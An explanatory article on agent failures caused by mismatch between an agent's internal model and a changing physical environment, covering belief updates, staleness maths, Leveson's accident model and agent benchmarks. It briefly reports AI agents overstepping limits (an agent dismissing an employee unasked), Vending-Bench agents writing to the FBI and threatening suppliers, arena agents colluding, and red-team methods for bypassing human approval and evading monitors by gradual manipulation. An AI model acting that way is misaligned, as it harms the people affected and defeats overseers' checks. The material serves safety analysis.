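# Non-adversarial failures from mismatch between an agent's internal model and the physical environment

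## What an internal model is and how it can be wrong

In engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Examples include robots, automated vehicles and language models that operate software tools. An agent chooses its actions using an internal model, which is everything it represents about its surroundings, including the objects present, their current condition and the effects it expects its own actions to have. A mismatch occurs when the internal model differs from the physical environment enough to change which action is right. The agent can then fail even though all its parts work as designed and nobody is trying to make it fail.

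A warehouse robot might be sent to fetch a carton from shelf 14. Its map places the shelf in aisle C, where it was when the robot last drove past, but an hour ago a worker pushed the shelf to aisle E to make room for a delivery. The robot plans a sensible route, follows it without error, stops where the shelf used to stand and reaches for a carton that isn't there. Only the map is wrong, since the camera and motors work and the planning software does what its programmers intended.

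Many places are semi-static, as Qian, Du and colleagues (2026) call them in *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators*. Most objects there stay put over short periods but may appear, disappear or shift between a robot's visits. The researchers note that most navigation software either assumes a static world with a map made in advance or tracks only things that move while the robot is watching.

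### The control loop

The robot works in a loop. Its sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image or a count of wheel turns. The robot combines this with what it has already stored to form an estimate, its current view of the facts relevant to the task. It chooses an action based on the estimate and carries it out. The action changes the surroundings, the sensors register part of the change, and this feedback goes into the next estimate. In aisle C the estimate was wrong, and the error carried through to the robot's action even though the robot made no mistake in choosing or carrying out that action.

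Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based an account of accidents on this loop. According to her book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process it controls, which she calls the process model. This model contains the current values of the variables, how they should relate to each other, and how the process can change. A simple thermostat needs only the room temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a few rules about heating, while air traffic control needs a very large model of the same general type. An accident can follow when the process model does not match the real state, because the controller then issues commands that suit the model and not the process. For instance, the software of the Mars Polar Lander registered a landing that had not yet happened and shut down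 the descent engines.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, attributes mismatches between the model and the environment to a model that was flawed from the start or to feedback that is incorrect, missing or delayed. In the warehouse, someone may have entered shelf 14 under the wrong aisle on the day of installation, the camera may misread a label, or aisle C may have no sensor. The worker may also have reported the move properly, but the message may reach the robot after it has set off. Leveson's earlier book adds that a controller may receive good feedback and still update its model wrongly.

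Leveson also claims that accidents most often result from these inconsistencies, particularly accidents in which no component fails. Her examples are individual cases, so they establish the mechanism well but don't show how often it causes accidents. Her account is now the basis of a hazard-analysis method widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry.

### Partial observability and the notation

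The robot cannot see the whole warehouse at once. Shelves block its view, its camera has a limited range, and some important facts, such as the weight inside a closed carton, never appear in an image. This condition, in which an agent's sensors provide only some of the facts that determine the right action, is called partial observability. Robots always operate under it, and *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) makes the stronger claim that a robot never knows its exact state. Two different situations may also produce the same observation. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe an office robot to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a building but unable to tell whether it is on the fourth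 floor or the seventh.

A little notation keeps the parts separate. Let *s* stand for the true state of the environment and *b* for the agent's estimate of it. Let *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) be the true transition rule, which gives the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. The agent has its own version of that rule, *P̂* (read "P-hat"), and chooses its actions using *b* and *P̂*, never *s* and *P* directly. When *b* is a probability distribution over possible states, it is called a belief state, and the agent revises it after each action *a* and observation *o* by Bayes' rule:

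b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P̂(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ η

The sum is the agent's prediction of where its action has led. *O* is the probability of seeing *o* if *s′* were the true state, so multiplying by it shifts probability toward the states that fit the observation. The divisor η makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to an agent on a row of four squares. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the others, which look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent one square in the opposite direction. If there is no room to move, the agent stays put. The agent begins with a third of its belief on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief across squares 1 to 4 is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, 0.736 of its belief is on square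 4.

Now suppose the floor has changed so that a move east succeeds only half the time, but the agent still uses 0.9 in its calculations. Its observations and arithmetic are accurate, and it again assigns a probability of 0.736 to square 4. An agent with the true rule would assign 0.167 to square 4 and 0.5 to square 1, at the far end of the row. The error in *P̂* has caused an error in *b*, so the agent is confident in the wrong square.

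The textbook theory excludes this case by assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues pose the problem of how to act "given a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which means assuming that *P̂* equals *P*. The belief state can then represent uncertainty about where the agent is, but not about whether its rule is right. Partial observability is therefore not itself a mismatch. If an agent has no evidence to distinguish three squares and divides its belief evenly among them, it is uncertain but not mistaken. Practitioners know that the assumption of a correct model is optimistic. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) lists inaccurate models, fast-changing environments and noisy sensing among the ordinary sources of uncertainty in robots.

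The same symbols apply to agents built on large language models, though *b* has a looser meaning. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the estimate is a short text containing the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried, the actions available and a few saved observations. It contains no probabilities, and the agent has access to neither *s* nor *P*. *EvoBelief* (2026) stores the two halves of the internal model in separate records. After every episode, the system clears the record of what the agent believes about the current situation but keeps the record of how this environment responds to actions.

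The separation helps an agent decide whether to look again. An agent can treat disagreement among many simulated futures as a sign of doubt, but *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the simulations may disagree because the present is unclear or because the future is random, and that another look helps only when the present is unclear. For example, a driver unsure about the blind spot should check it before changing lanes.

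### Four kinds of mismatch

In the moved-shelf example, the robot's map entry for shelf 14 is out of date. The entry was correct when the robot made it. Then *s* changed but *b* did not, because the move was a silent change, one that the robot could discover only by looking. Until it turns into aisle C, the robot has no evidence against its map.

Suppose the robot has now arrived, and the camera returns a clear image of bare floor. The estimate should change. But the designer may have reasonably given the stored map more weight than a single image, because glare or a passing forklift can hide a shelf. The estimate then stays wrong despite the evidence, and the robot backs up, approaches and reaches out again. In the extreme case, *b* gives no probability to shelf 14 standing in aisle E, and *P̂* gives no probability to shelves changing aisles. The sum in the update rule is then zero for that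 state, and no image, however clear, can raise the state's probability.

In another aisle a shelf has collapsed and its cartons lie across the floor under a torn plastic sheet. The robot's software sorts objects into shelves, people, vehicles and walls, so it must either assign the heap to one of those categories or discard it as noise. The true state is missing from the list, and changing how belief is distributed among the listed states would not fix that. A missing response can be just as bad. The software might correctly label a fallen load but contain no instruction for what to do next.

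An agent can represent the present correctly and still mispredict the effect of its action, which is an error in *P̂*. Suppose shelf 14 is where the map places it and every label is correct. The robot brakes in front of the shelf, but its engineers measured stopping distances on dry concrete, and cleaners have since waxed the floor. The robot slides half a metre too far and hits the shelf.

The boundaries between these kinds of error depend partly on what the designer chose to represent. If the robot's model had an entry for the floor's grip, the waxed floor would be another case of an outdated value. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists five failure modes for the predictive models inside agents, including confusing states that look alike (two nearly identical pages of a program, two slightly different kitchens) and making overconfident predictions after a layout or an object has changed.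 This section instead groups errors by what would fix them. A new observation can correct an outdated value, but it does nothing for an estimate that discounts the observation and little for a model that lacks the right category.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, arguably combined all four kinds. According to Leveson's reconstruction, operators were restarting a reactor after a stop to replace its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, so designers and operators thought a runaway reaction was impossible. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. The automatic control system was configured for normal running and had no response that would stop a restart when temperature and pressure climbed. The operators took the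 alarms and pressure swings for normal features of a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat, which produced more gas. A protection device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. No safety device failed before the reactor burst. The wrong beliefs help explain actions that otherwise look negligent, but they are only part of the explanation, since Leveson also finds poor training, too few temperature sensors and weak management of change.

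### What does not count as a mismatch

Three other faults can leave the robot empty-handed in aisle C. A motor may seize, which is a component failure. The order system may have sent the robot for a carton that the customer had cancelled, giving it a wrong goal that even a perfect map would not correct. Or the robot's map may correctly place shelf 14 in aisle E, but a bug in the route planner sends the robot to aisle C, which is a reasoning error. Leveson likewise treats incorrect algorithms and failed components as separate causes from an inconsistent process model, and Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, list the world-modelling problems of language-model agents separately from problems of reasoning and execution.

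Most failures can be classified by asking whether the agent would have acted correctly if *b* were replaced with the true state and *P̂* with the true rule, with everything else unchanged. If so, the failure was a mismatch. Broken sensors are a borderline case, because a dead camera is a component failure that produces a wrong estimate.

The test is harder to apply to language-model agents, because the same model often maintains the estimate and chooses the action in one stretch of generated text. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) addressed this by having the agent write out its view of the world as a structured record at every step. They ran the agent in simulated puzzles, navigation tasks and chains of tool calls, and compared its record with the true state, which a program tracked throughout.

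### Why a wrong model can do no harm for a long time

The robot's map became wrong when the worker moved the shelf, but this had no effect for the next hour because every order sent the robot elsewhere, on trips where the true map and the stored map gave the same route. An error in *b* or *P̂* does damage only when it leads the agent to act differently than it would with a correct model. This is why Qian and colleagues prioritize the parts of a map near the robot's planned path, where outdated information about a blind corner can cause a collision or leave the robot stuck. Their robot turns a camera on its arm towards uncertain regions along its path, and they measured lower navigation risk than with cameras whose aim did not depend on the task. They made those comparisons in static scenes and offer only demonstrations for scenes that changed.

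The delay between error and damage also appears in experiments on language-model agents. Song and Cai examined failed runs near the level of difficulty at which the success rate collapsed. In 71 to 78 per cent of these runs, depending on the task and the model, the agent's record had lost the true state before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps before. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The models were small (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) and the simulations were tidy, with no outside changes, so the two-step interval is weak evidence of how long an error would stay hidden in a warehouse.

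An invalid action can alert an observer that an agent's internal model is wrong, but an agent can also take valid actions while its model is wrong. To measure this mismatch, Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, scored each action 1 if it was permissible at that point and 0 if not, then subtracted a score from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of the agent's picture of the task. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant problems, the difference reached 0.857 at the stage where agents drew intermediate conclusions. The exact figure depends on how the researchers reconstructed the agent's picture from its log, but a gap this large means the agents were taking permissible steps with a largely wrong picture of the task's state.

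## How these failures differ from attacks

An attacker can also cause a mismatch. Someone who wanted the warehouse robot to fail could enter a false location for shelf 14, and the robot would drive to the wrong aisle, just as it did after the worker moved the shelf. But the worker moved the shelf to make room for a delivery, while the attacker would choose the false entry because it would make the robot fail.

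A failure is not adversarial just because a person was involved. Someone who steals a stop sign to hang on a bedroom wall changes the road that an automated car relies on, but doesn't choose the sign for its effect on the car. Actions that the model misjudges can also be selected without an attacker, because a planner that searches for the action its model rates highest tends to pick one whose results the model overestimates.

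### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Let *d* stand for a disturbance, meaning any condition that makes the internal model wrong, such as a moved shelf or a snow-covered sign. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability of meeting it in normal use and *L*(*d*) the loss that follows. Ordinary risk is the expected loss, an average over the conditions that occur:

Ordinary risk = Σ p(d) × L(d), summed over all d

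An attacker does not leave *d* to chance. If *A* is the set of disturbances the attacker can produce, the risk is the largest loss in that set:

Risk under attack = max L(d), over d in A

The formula for attacks does not contain *p*(*d*), so a disturbance that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one if the attacker can produce it. Locks and passwords help because they make *A* smaller. Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise between the two formulas. It minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the one in the data (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*). A designer could use it to prepare for a wetter year than the last without assuming an attacker.

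Suppose a company's delivery robots mistake the reflection at a flooded kerb for a deep hole and stop in the road. Robots meet a flooded kerb at 1 crossing in 10,000, and each stoppage costs £100, so the expected loss in normal use is a penny per crossing. Someone who knows about this fault and can flood a kerb will stop the robot every time, costing the company £100 at each crossing they choose.

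Now suppose the company runs 1,000 robots and each makes one crossing an hour. If wet kerbs turn up independently, the fleet has about one stop every ten hours, and two or more robots stop in the same hour in about 0.5 per cent of hours. Suppose instead that the kerbs are dry except in a storm that floods all of them for one hour in every 10,000, or about once in fourteen months. Each robot still meets a wet kerb at 1 crossing in 10,000 on average, but all 1,000 robots stop within the same hour. A crew of 20 people, each freeing four robots an hour, would need twelve and a half hours to free them all.

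No attacker chose the storm, so the expected-loss formula still applies, but the company has to apply it to the whole fleet at once. If 1,000 robots block a city together, they cause a greater loss than 1,000 separate stoppages. Robotaxis did this on a smaller scale during a power cut in San Francisco. The same wrong belief can also affect several sites. Leveson reports that the changed catalyst behind the Moerdijk explosion had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

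### Consequences for testing, monitoring and responsibility

If the company wants 95 per cent confidence that its robots stop at fewer than 1 crossing in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 test crossings without a stoppage. Those crossings must resemble normal use, and 30,000 of them in a dry summer would not show how the robots behave in the storm. The same test gives little protection against attack. Robots with a fault that appears at one crossing in a million would pass the test 97 times in 100. The fault would rarely trouble ordinary users, but an attacker who knew the trigger could use it at will. Testers therefore have to search for such faults deliberately, often through red teaming, in which people play the part of attackers.

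Red teaming produces a different kind of evidence from random trials. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of red-team exercises against working agents. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness, bypassing it at "very high frequency", for example by wearing people down with requests. That frequency shows how often skilled people succeeded when they tried, not how often approval fails when nobody is trying to defeat it.

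The frequency of attacks is also harder to estimate. Weather records give the company a fair idea of how often kerbs flood, and a newspaper report about the fault does not change that frequency, but it may change how often attacks occur. If attackers wet the kerb at just 1 crossing in 1,000, the average loss rises from 1 penny to about 11 pence per crossing. The company has no long record from which to predict how often attackers will do this.

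An attacker can also adapt to a monitor. Suppose the robot raises an alarm whenever its position sensor jumps by more than two metres between readings. Slow drift won't trigger the alarm, but engineers who lower the threshold to one metre will catch some faults they missed before. An attacker who forges the readings and learns the new threshold can use smaller steps. Microsoft's red team found that similar gradual manipulation was highly effective against language-model agents, because no single step looked abnormal and most of the systems couldn't analyse a whole session. Weather doesn't adapt to the threshold, but a monitor that shares the agent's wrong assumption can still miss bad weather every time.

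Responsibility is harder to assign after an attack because another person's act comes between the designer and the damage. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) raise this problem for developers who unknowingly build on a model that someone has tampered with. They ask whether the site that hosted the model failed in a duty of care and whether the developer is liable to customers, but answer neither question. They also judge that 7 of their 11 kinds of attack involve no breach of access rights in the traditional technical sense, since the attacker only gives the system inputs that any user could send. When a storm causes the failure, there is no attacker to pursue, so investigators turn to the people who designed the robot, approved it for those streets and kept it running.

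### Three pairs with the same effect

A faded stop sign and a deliberately altered one can both lead an automated car to drive through a junction. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a similar comparison from earlier research, in which designers who prepare for an attacker may neglect the more realistic case of the wind blowing the sign down. A stored map of stop signs could protect the car in all three cases. Inspections help more against fading than against tampering. Signs of the same age fade at similar rates, so one faded sign gives the road authority a reason to check the others. An attacker may alter the sign at the most dangerous junction after the inspector has left.

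An outdated map record and a falsified one can put shelf 14 in the same wrong aisle. The robot could ignore records more than an hour old, which would catch many outdated entries but not a false entry made a minute ago. Limiting who may edit the map would stop many forgeries, but legitimate entries would still go out of date.

Sensor drift and a forged signal can both shift a robot's estimated position by three metres. A second sensor is a good defence against drift if the two drift independently. If each is wrong on 1 day in 1,000, both are wrong on about 1 day in a million. This calculation fails if a forger can reach both sensors or if a heatwave affects both.

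In each pair, the estimate *b* differs from the true state *s* in the same way, so the robot takes the same wrong action. A new, trustworthy observation of the surroundings would correct the estimate whatever the cause. Checks on the information itself, such as its age, author or signature, usually catch only one member of the pair.

### Where taxonomies draw the line

Neumann's 1994 book *Computer-Related Risks* already separated inadvertent mistakes in using a system from wilful misuse, according to *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019). Siva Kumar and colleagues then applied this distinction to machine learning, listing 11 intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and 6 unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

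Distribution shift is classed as an unintentional failure. In one experiment, researchers trained two agents to reach a goal in a simulation without touching lava. Both succeeded until the researchers moved the lava slightly, and then both agents failed to avoid it. "Natural adversarial examples" are also classed as unintentional failures. These are unaltered inputs that researchers find by looking for cases a system gets wrong. The researchers select the inputs but do not change the environment.

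Microsoft's more recent taxonomy for agents, announced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), divides failures by the harm they cause rather than by intent. Security failures damage the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, while safety failures harm users or society. In the whitepaper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues class "excessive agency" as a security failure, but their example has no attacker: a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without asking. They also note that an agent may come to pursue an unwanted purpose through benign faults in its data or models or through an attack.

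None of the whitepaper's 27 headings mentions an outdated record or a changed environment. The seven categories that Microsoft added in 2026 all concern attacks or information that helps an attacker, and the update mentions interaction with the physical environment only as a capability likely to lead to further failures. This emphasis reflects how the red team gathered its evidence and does not measure how often agents fail without an attacker.

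The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues produced a taxonomy for NIST that, according to the OECD, pairs each class of attack with countermeasures and their limits. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers attacks and deliberately planted backdoors, but also uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security, such as models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue the wrong objectives. A robot with the right objective but an outdated map fits those examples poorly, although NIST does ask how people manage agents' interactions with machinery.

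### The case for analysing them together

Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA, does not separate intentional from unintentional causes. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, find the control actions that could lead to them, and look for scenarios in which the controller would issue those actions. In the warehouse, one unsafe action is reaching for a carton where there is no shelf. A moved shelf or a false map entry can lead to this action, and a rule that the arm must not extend until the camera confirms the shelf could prevent it in either case. Leveson therefore defines risk by how effectively the controls enforce such rules, not by the probability of failures.

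*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) also disregards intention. It groups the failures of language-model agents by where a repair belongs: in the software around the agents, in one agent's role, or in the knowledge supplied for the task.

Leveson's approach has a practical advantage, because a team looking only for attackers may never think of the delivery that displaced shelf 14. But the cause still matters when engineers judge whether a control is strong enough. The camera check may work on nearly every ordinary day and still fail against someone who can interfere with the camera. It therefore makes sense to search for scenarios regardless of intent, then test each control separately against ordinary conditions and against an adversary.

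### Whether defences transfer

Taori and colleagues tested a version of the idea that a system able to withstand attacks should also cope easily with ordinary change. They compared 204 image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, under 213 test conditions. The reference point was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the synthetic conditions, the researchers blurred the pictures, added noise, simulated fog, or made tiny changes calculated to cause errors. The natural conditions used only unmodified pictures, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the original test set.

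A better classifier usually does better on every test, so the researchers had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They defined effective robustness, ρ, for a classifier *f*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed test. The function β gives the accuracy expected on the changed test for a classifier with standard accuracy acc₁ and no special protection. A positive ρ means the classifier is more accurate on the changed test than expected.

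Robustness to synthetic changes barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. A good score against attacks was therefore poor evidence of reliability on newly collected photographs. Some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than the averages did, so a synthetic test could still be useful.

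Adversarial training, which exposes a classifier to attacked images while it learns, gave a mixed result on video. For each video, the researchers took the classifier's worst result among neighbouring frames that look alike to a person. On one video set, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, meaning they lost less accuracy between frames than expected. But they started from such a low accuracy that they still scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than comparable classifiers without the training. Adversarial training may have had an effect on this test because the test, like the attack formula, scores the worst case in a small neighbourhood.

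One exception was an adversarially trained classifier that gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Larger and more varied training sets also helped on several natural tests, though even the best classifier trained this way only reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another classifier, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, showed no benefit on ImageNetV2.

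These results are for image classifiers from 2020, which label pictures and take no actions. They are good evidence against assuming that robustness transfers, but their numbers do not apply to today's robots or language-model agents.

Recent proposals for agents generally treat these failures and attacks separately. For changed surroundings, Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend research on recognising unfamiliar conditions and on planning that accounts for the agent's uncertainty. For malicious inputs, they suggest automated red teaming and sandboxing, which confines risky behaviour to a restricted space. These are research directions, and the chapter reports no experiment comparing how well each remedy works on the other problem.

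Some security controls should also help with ordinary mismatches, because they limit damage whatever its cause. Bryan and colleagues recommend restricting the parts of the environment an agent can affect. For example, a robot confined to aisle C cannot hit anything in aisle E. Microsoft's 2026 update recommends stricter human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also advises building the approval request from the commands the agent is about to issue, since a compromised agent might describe them misleadingly. But if the agent's map is outdated, the command to fetch a carton from aisle C would look normal, and the approver would need a current view of the aisle to notice the problem.

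## When the environment changes after the agent has looked

At 9.00 a warehouse robot drives past loading bay 6 and its camera shows an empty floor, so the robot records the bay as empty. At 9.20 it receives an order to put down a pallet and plans a route to bay 6, the nearest free space. At 9.25 a driver leaves a crate of glassware there. The robot arrives at 9.30 with the pallet blocking its forward camera and lowers the half-tonne pallet onto the crate.

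The plan was still correct at 9.20, but at 9.25 the observation behind it became stale, like the map entry for shelf 14 after the worker moved the shelf. Programmers call the result a check-then-act error, because the agent checks a condition and then acts as though it still holds. In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in booking software, where an agent confirms that a hotel room is free but someone else reserves it before the agent finishes booking.

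### How quickly an observation goes stale

Suppose a fact changes at random, at an average rate *r*, and is no more likely to change at one time than another. The chance that it survives unchanged for a time *t* is exp(−*rt*), so the chance that an observation of age *t* is stale is:

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−r × t)

If workers move shelf 14 once every ten days on average, *r* is 0.1 per day, and a day-old record of its position has a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrong. Most plans rely on several facts, which makes an error more likely. If a plan relies on ten independent facts of the same kind and age, the chance that all ten still hold is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is out of date.

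These figures assume that the shelves change independently. If all ten always change together, the chance of an error falls back to 9.5 per cent, but all ten records then go wrong at once. The figures also assume a constant rate of change. Real rates vary over the day, so a record made at six in the evening may become only slightly less reliable before the morning delivery. The formula also counts a door that has opened and closed again as changed, although its record is still correct. For a door that switches between open and shut at rate *r*, the chance of a wrong record is ½ × (1 − exp(−2*rt*)), which never exceeds one half.

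Looking again has a cost, so the robot should not do it before every action. Say that a trip to the wrong aisle costs £20 and a detour to look at the shelf first costs 50p. Going without looking has an expected loss of £20 × (1 − exp(−*rt*)), and the detour is worthwhile once that loss exceeds 50p:

20 × (1 − exp(−0.1t)) > 0.5, so t > −10 × ln(0.975) = 0.253 days

That is about six hours. For any loss *L* and checking cost *c*, the threshold is −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) ÷ *r*. If the mistake would cost £2,000, the robot should look again after less than four minutes. If a plan depends on ten such facts and one look can update them all, the threshold for a £20 loss is 36 minutes.

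This rule assumes that a look always reveals a change and that the robot can avoid the whole loss. If the camera detects a moved shelf only four times in five, looking saves £16 of the £20, and the threshold rises to about seven and a half hours. The robot also needs a value for *r*, which it can estimate from its own visits. If it visits once a week and finds the shelf moved half the time, the right estimate is one move every ten days. Counting half a move per week would give one every fourteen days, but that ignores the weeks in which workers moved the shelf twice.

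### Loud, partial and silent changes

Yang and colleagues classify changes by how much the agent learns about them without looking. A loud event comes with an explicit notice, such as a message that shelf 14 is now in aisle E. A partial event reveals only some of the change. For example, the robot might hear that staff are rearranging aisle C, but would have to find out whether this affects shelf 14. The original move of shelf 14 was silent because nobody told the robot. For an automated car, a road closure can be loud, partial or silent, depending on what the city tells the car's operator.

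Reliable notices make old observations safer to use, because only unannounced changes need to count towards *r*. If staff report nine moves in ten, unreported moves happen once per hundred days. A day-old record is then stale only 1 per cent of the time, and the robot can wait two and a half days before a look is worth 50p. But if the reporting system breaks down, the robot can't tell whether it has received no notices because nothing has moved or because the reports aren't getting through.

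Yang and colleagues' results on ToolMaze, a test in which software tools fail partway through a task, give some idea of how much a notice helps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks when every tool worked. It still completed 67 per cent when a tool failed temporarily and returned an error message, but only 17 per cent when the tool temporarily returned wrong output with no error. When the failure was permanent, it completed 27 per cent with an error message and 14 per cent without, so a notice helps less when the agent also has to find another route. Corrupted output differs from a change in the surroundings, but in both cases nothing prompts the agent to check. A notice also doesn't help an agent that sees the change and ignores it.

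### Treating an expected event as having happened

An agent can also record a change before it happens. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language-model agents a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a daily fee of $2. The agents ordered stock by email, and it arrived a few days later. They instructed a second agent to do physical tasks, such as restocking the machine and collecting cash. Each model ran the business five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run.

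Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended below the starting $500. Every model had runs that collapsed. Backlund and Petersson found that the collapses usually began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the expected date in the supplier's confirmation, though they might not arrive until later that day. The agent ordered a restock in the morning and received an error because the storeroom was still empty.

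The agent could have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its stock only once, before the goods came. It then sent the supplier daily legal threats over products that had already arrived, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second.

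In terms of the update rule, the agents that restocked too early used *P̂* to predict the delivery and then skipped the observation that would have tested the prediction. A due date should raise the probability that the goods are in the storeroom, but the agent still needs to check. Limited memory does not seem to explain the collapses. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day the agent's memory filled up.

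These models are now old. The benchmark's successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and adds delays and adversarial suppliers. It also has an arena in which several agents compete, each with its own machine, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending test. In an August 2026 arena result, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the $2,218 from 2025, because the run length, competition and measure all differ. A high balance also doesn't establish that the agents have stopped restocking before deliveries arrive. *AutoVend* notes more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

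### Changes that happen while the agent is working

An agent's observation can go out of date while the agent is still thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with this delay. The agents operate a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service, across 1,120 scenarios. The clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, and messages arrive in the meantime. In one task, the agent has to arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if she replies with a different time. In another, it has to ask colleagues who is ordering the cab and order one if nobody answers within three minutes.

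GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, and scored 40.4 per cent on the tasks that required it to adapt to a change. It scored zero on the timed tasks because it took too long to think. When the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking, its timed score rose to 34.4 per cent. With minimal reasoning and the clock running, GPT-5 scored 5.2 per cent on the timed tasks, but its score on tasks that only required a long sequence of correct actions fell from 69.2 to 31.9 per cent.

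Newer models have improved more at adapting than at keeping time. In tests reported by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 55.0 per cent on adaptation and 4.4 per cent on the timed tasks. Its average of 56.4 covers only the five core groups of tasks, on which GPT-5 would average 48.2. GPT-5's average of 42.1 also includes two harder variants. Missing a deadline differs somewhat from acting on a stale observation, so the adaptation score is more relevant here. But even that score is weak evidence about silent changes, because the simulated phone alerts the agent to high-priority events by default.

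Information can also be stale when it arrives. Many language-model systems have a main agent that delegates parts of a task to subagents and continues working until they report back. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software repair in which one subagent reports that all tests pass and another then changes the code. The first report no longer applies, but nothing marks it as outdated. An agent that measures the age of an observation from when the report arrived, rather than from when the observation was made, will trust late reports too much.

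Zeng and colleagues ran nine agents on 200 tasks, three times with subagents' reports arriving one by one during the work (asynchronous delivery) and three times with all reports arriving together after the subagents had stopped (batched delivery). Average success was 26.0 per cent with asynchronous delivery and 29.7 per cent with batched. The difference is small, and the subagents ran separately in the two conditions, so their reports were not identical. However, all nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

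The researchers also scored how well each agent handled the most important report, from 0 to 100. The agents' averages ranged from 19.2 to 45.1, while programs written to give the correct response scored above 96. In the scenarios with outdated reports, such as an old offer that arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, the average was 40.2. The average for duplicate reports, where the agent mostly had to leave finished work alone, was 8.6. Some of these low scores come from runs that ended before the report arrived, which counted as zero.

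One remedy is to tell the agent to reconsider everything whenever a report comes in. Zeng and colleagues tried this with three agents, which gained only 2.6 to 3.5 points while making 7.5 to 10.2 per cent more calls to the model. They did not report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans, so the gain may have been small because the agents ignored the instruction or because rebuilding helps little.

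### Simulated homes and robots

Vending-Bench, Gaia2 and Async-RBench exist entirely in software. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a physical setting. Its simulated home recalculates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second, so an air conditioner set to 25°C cools the room gradually. Agents receive requests such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes.

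To carry out that request, the agent reads the dishwasher's remaining time, calculates when it should finish and schedules the lights to turn off then. If someone pauses the dishwasher to add a plate, the lights will go out before it finishes. The simulator confirms that it has registered the schedule but does not check whether the commands will work, because in a real home the devices may change before the scheduled time. If a command later fails, the agent receives no error message.

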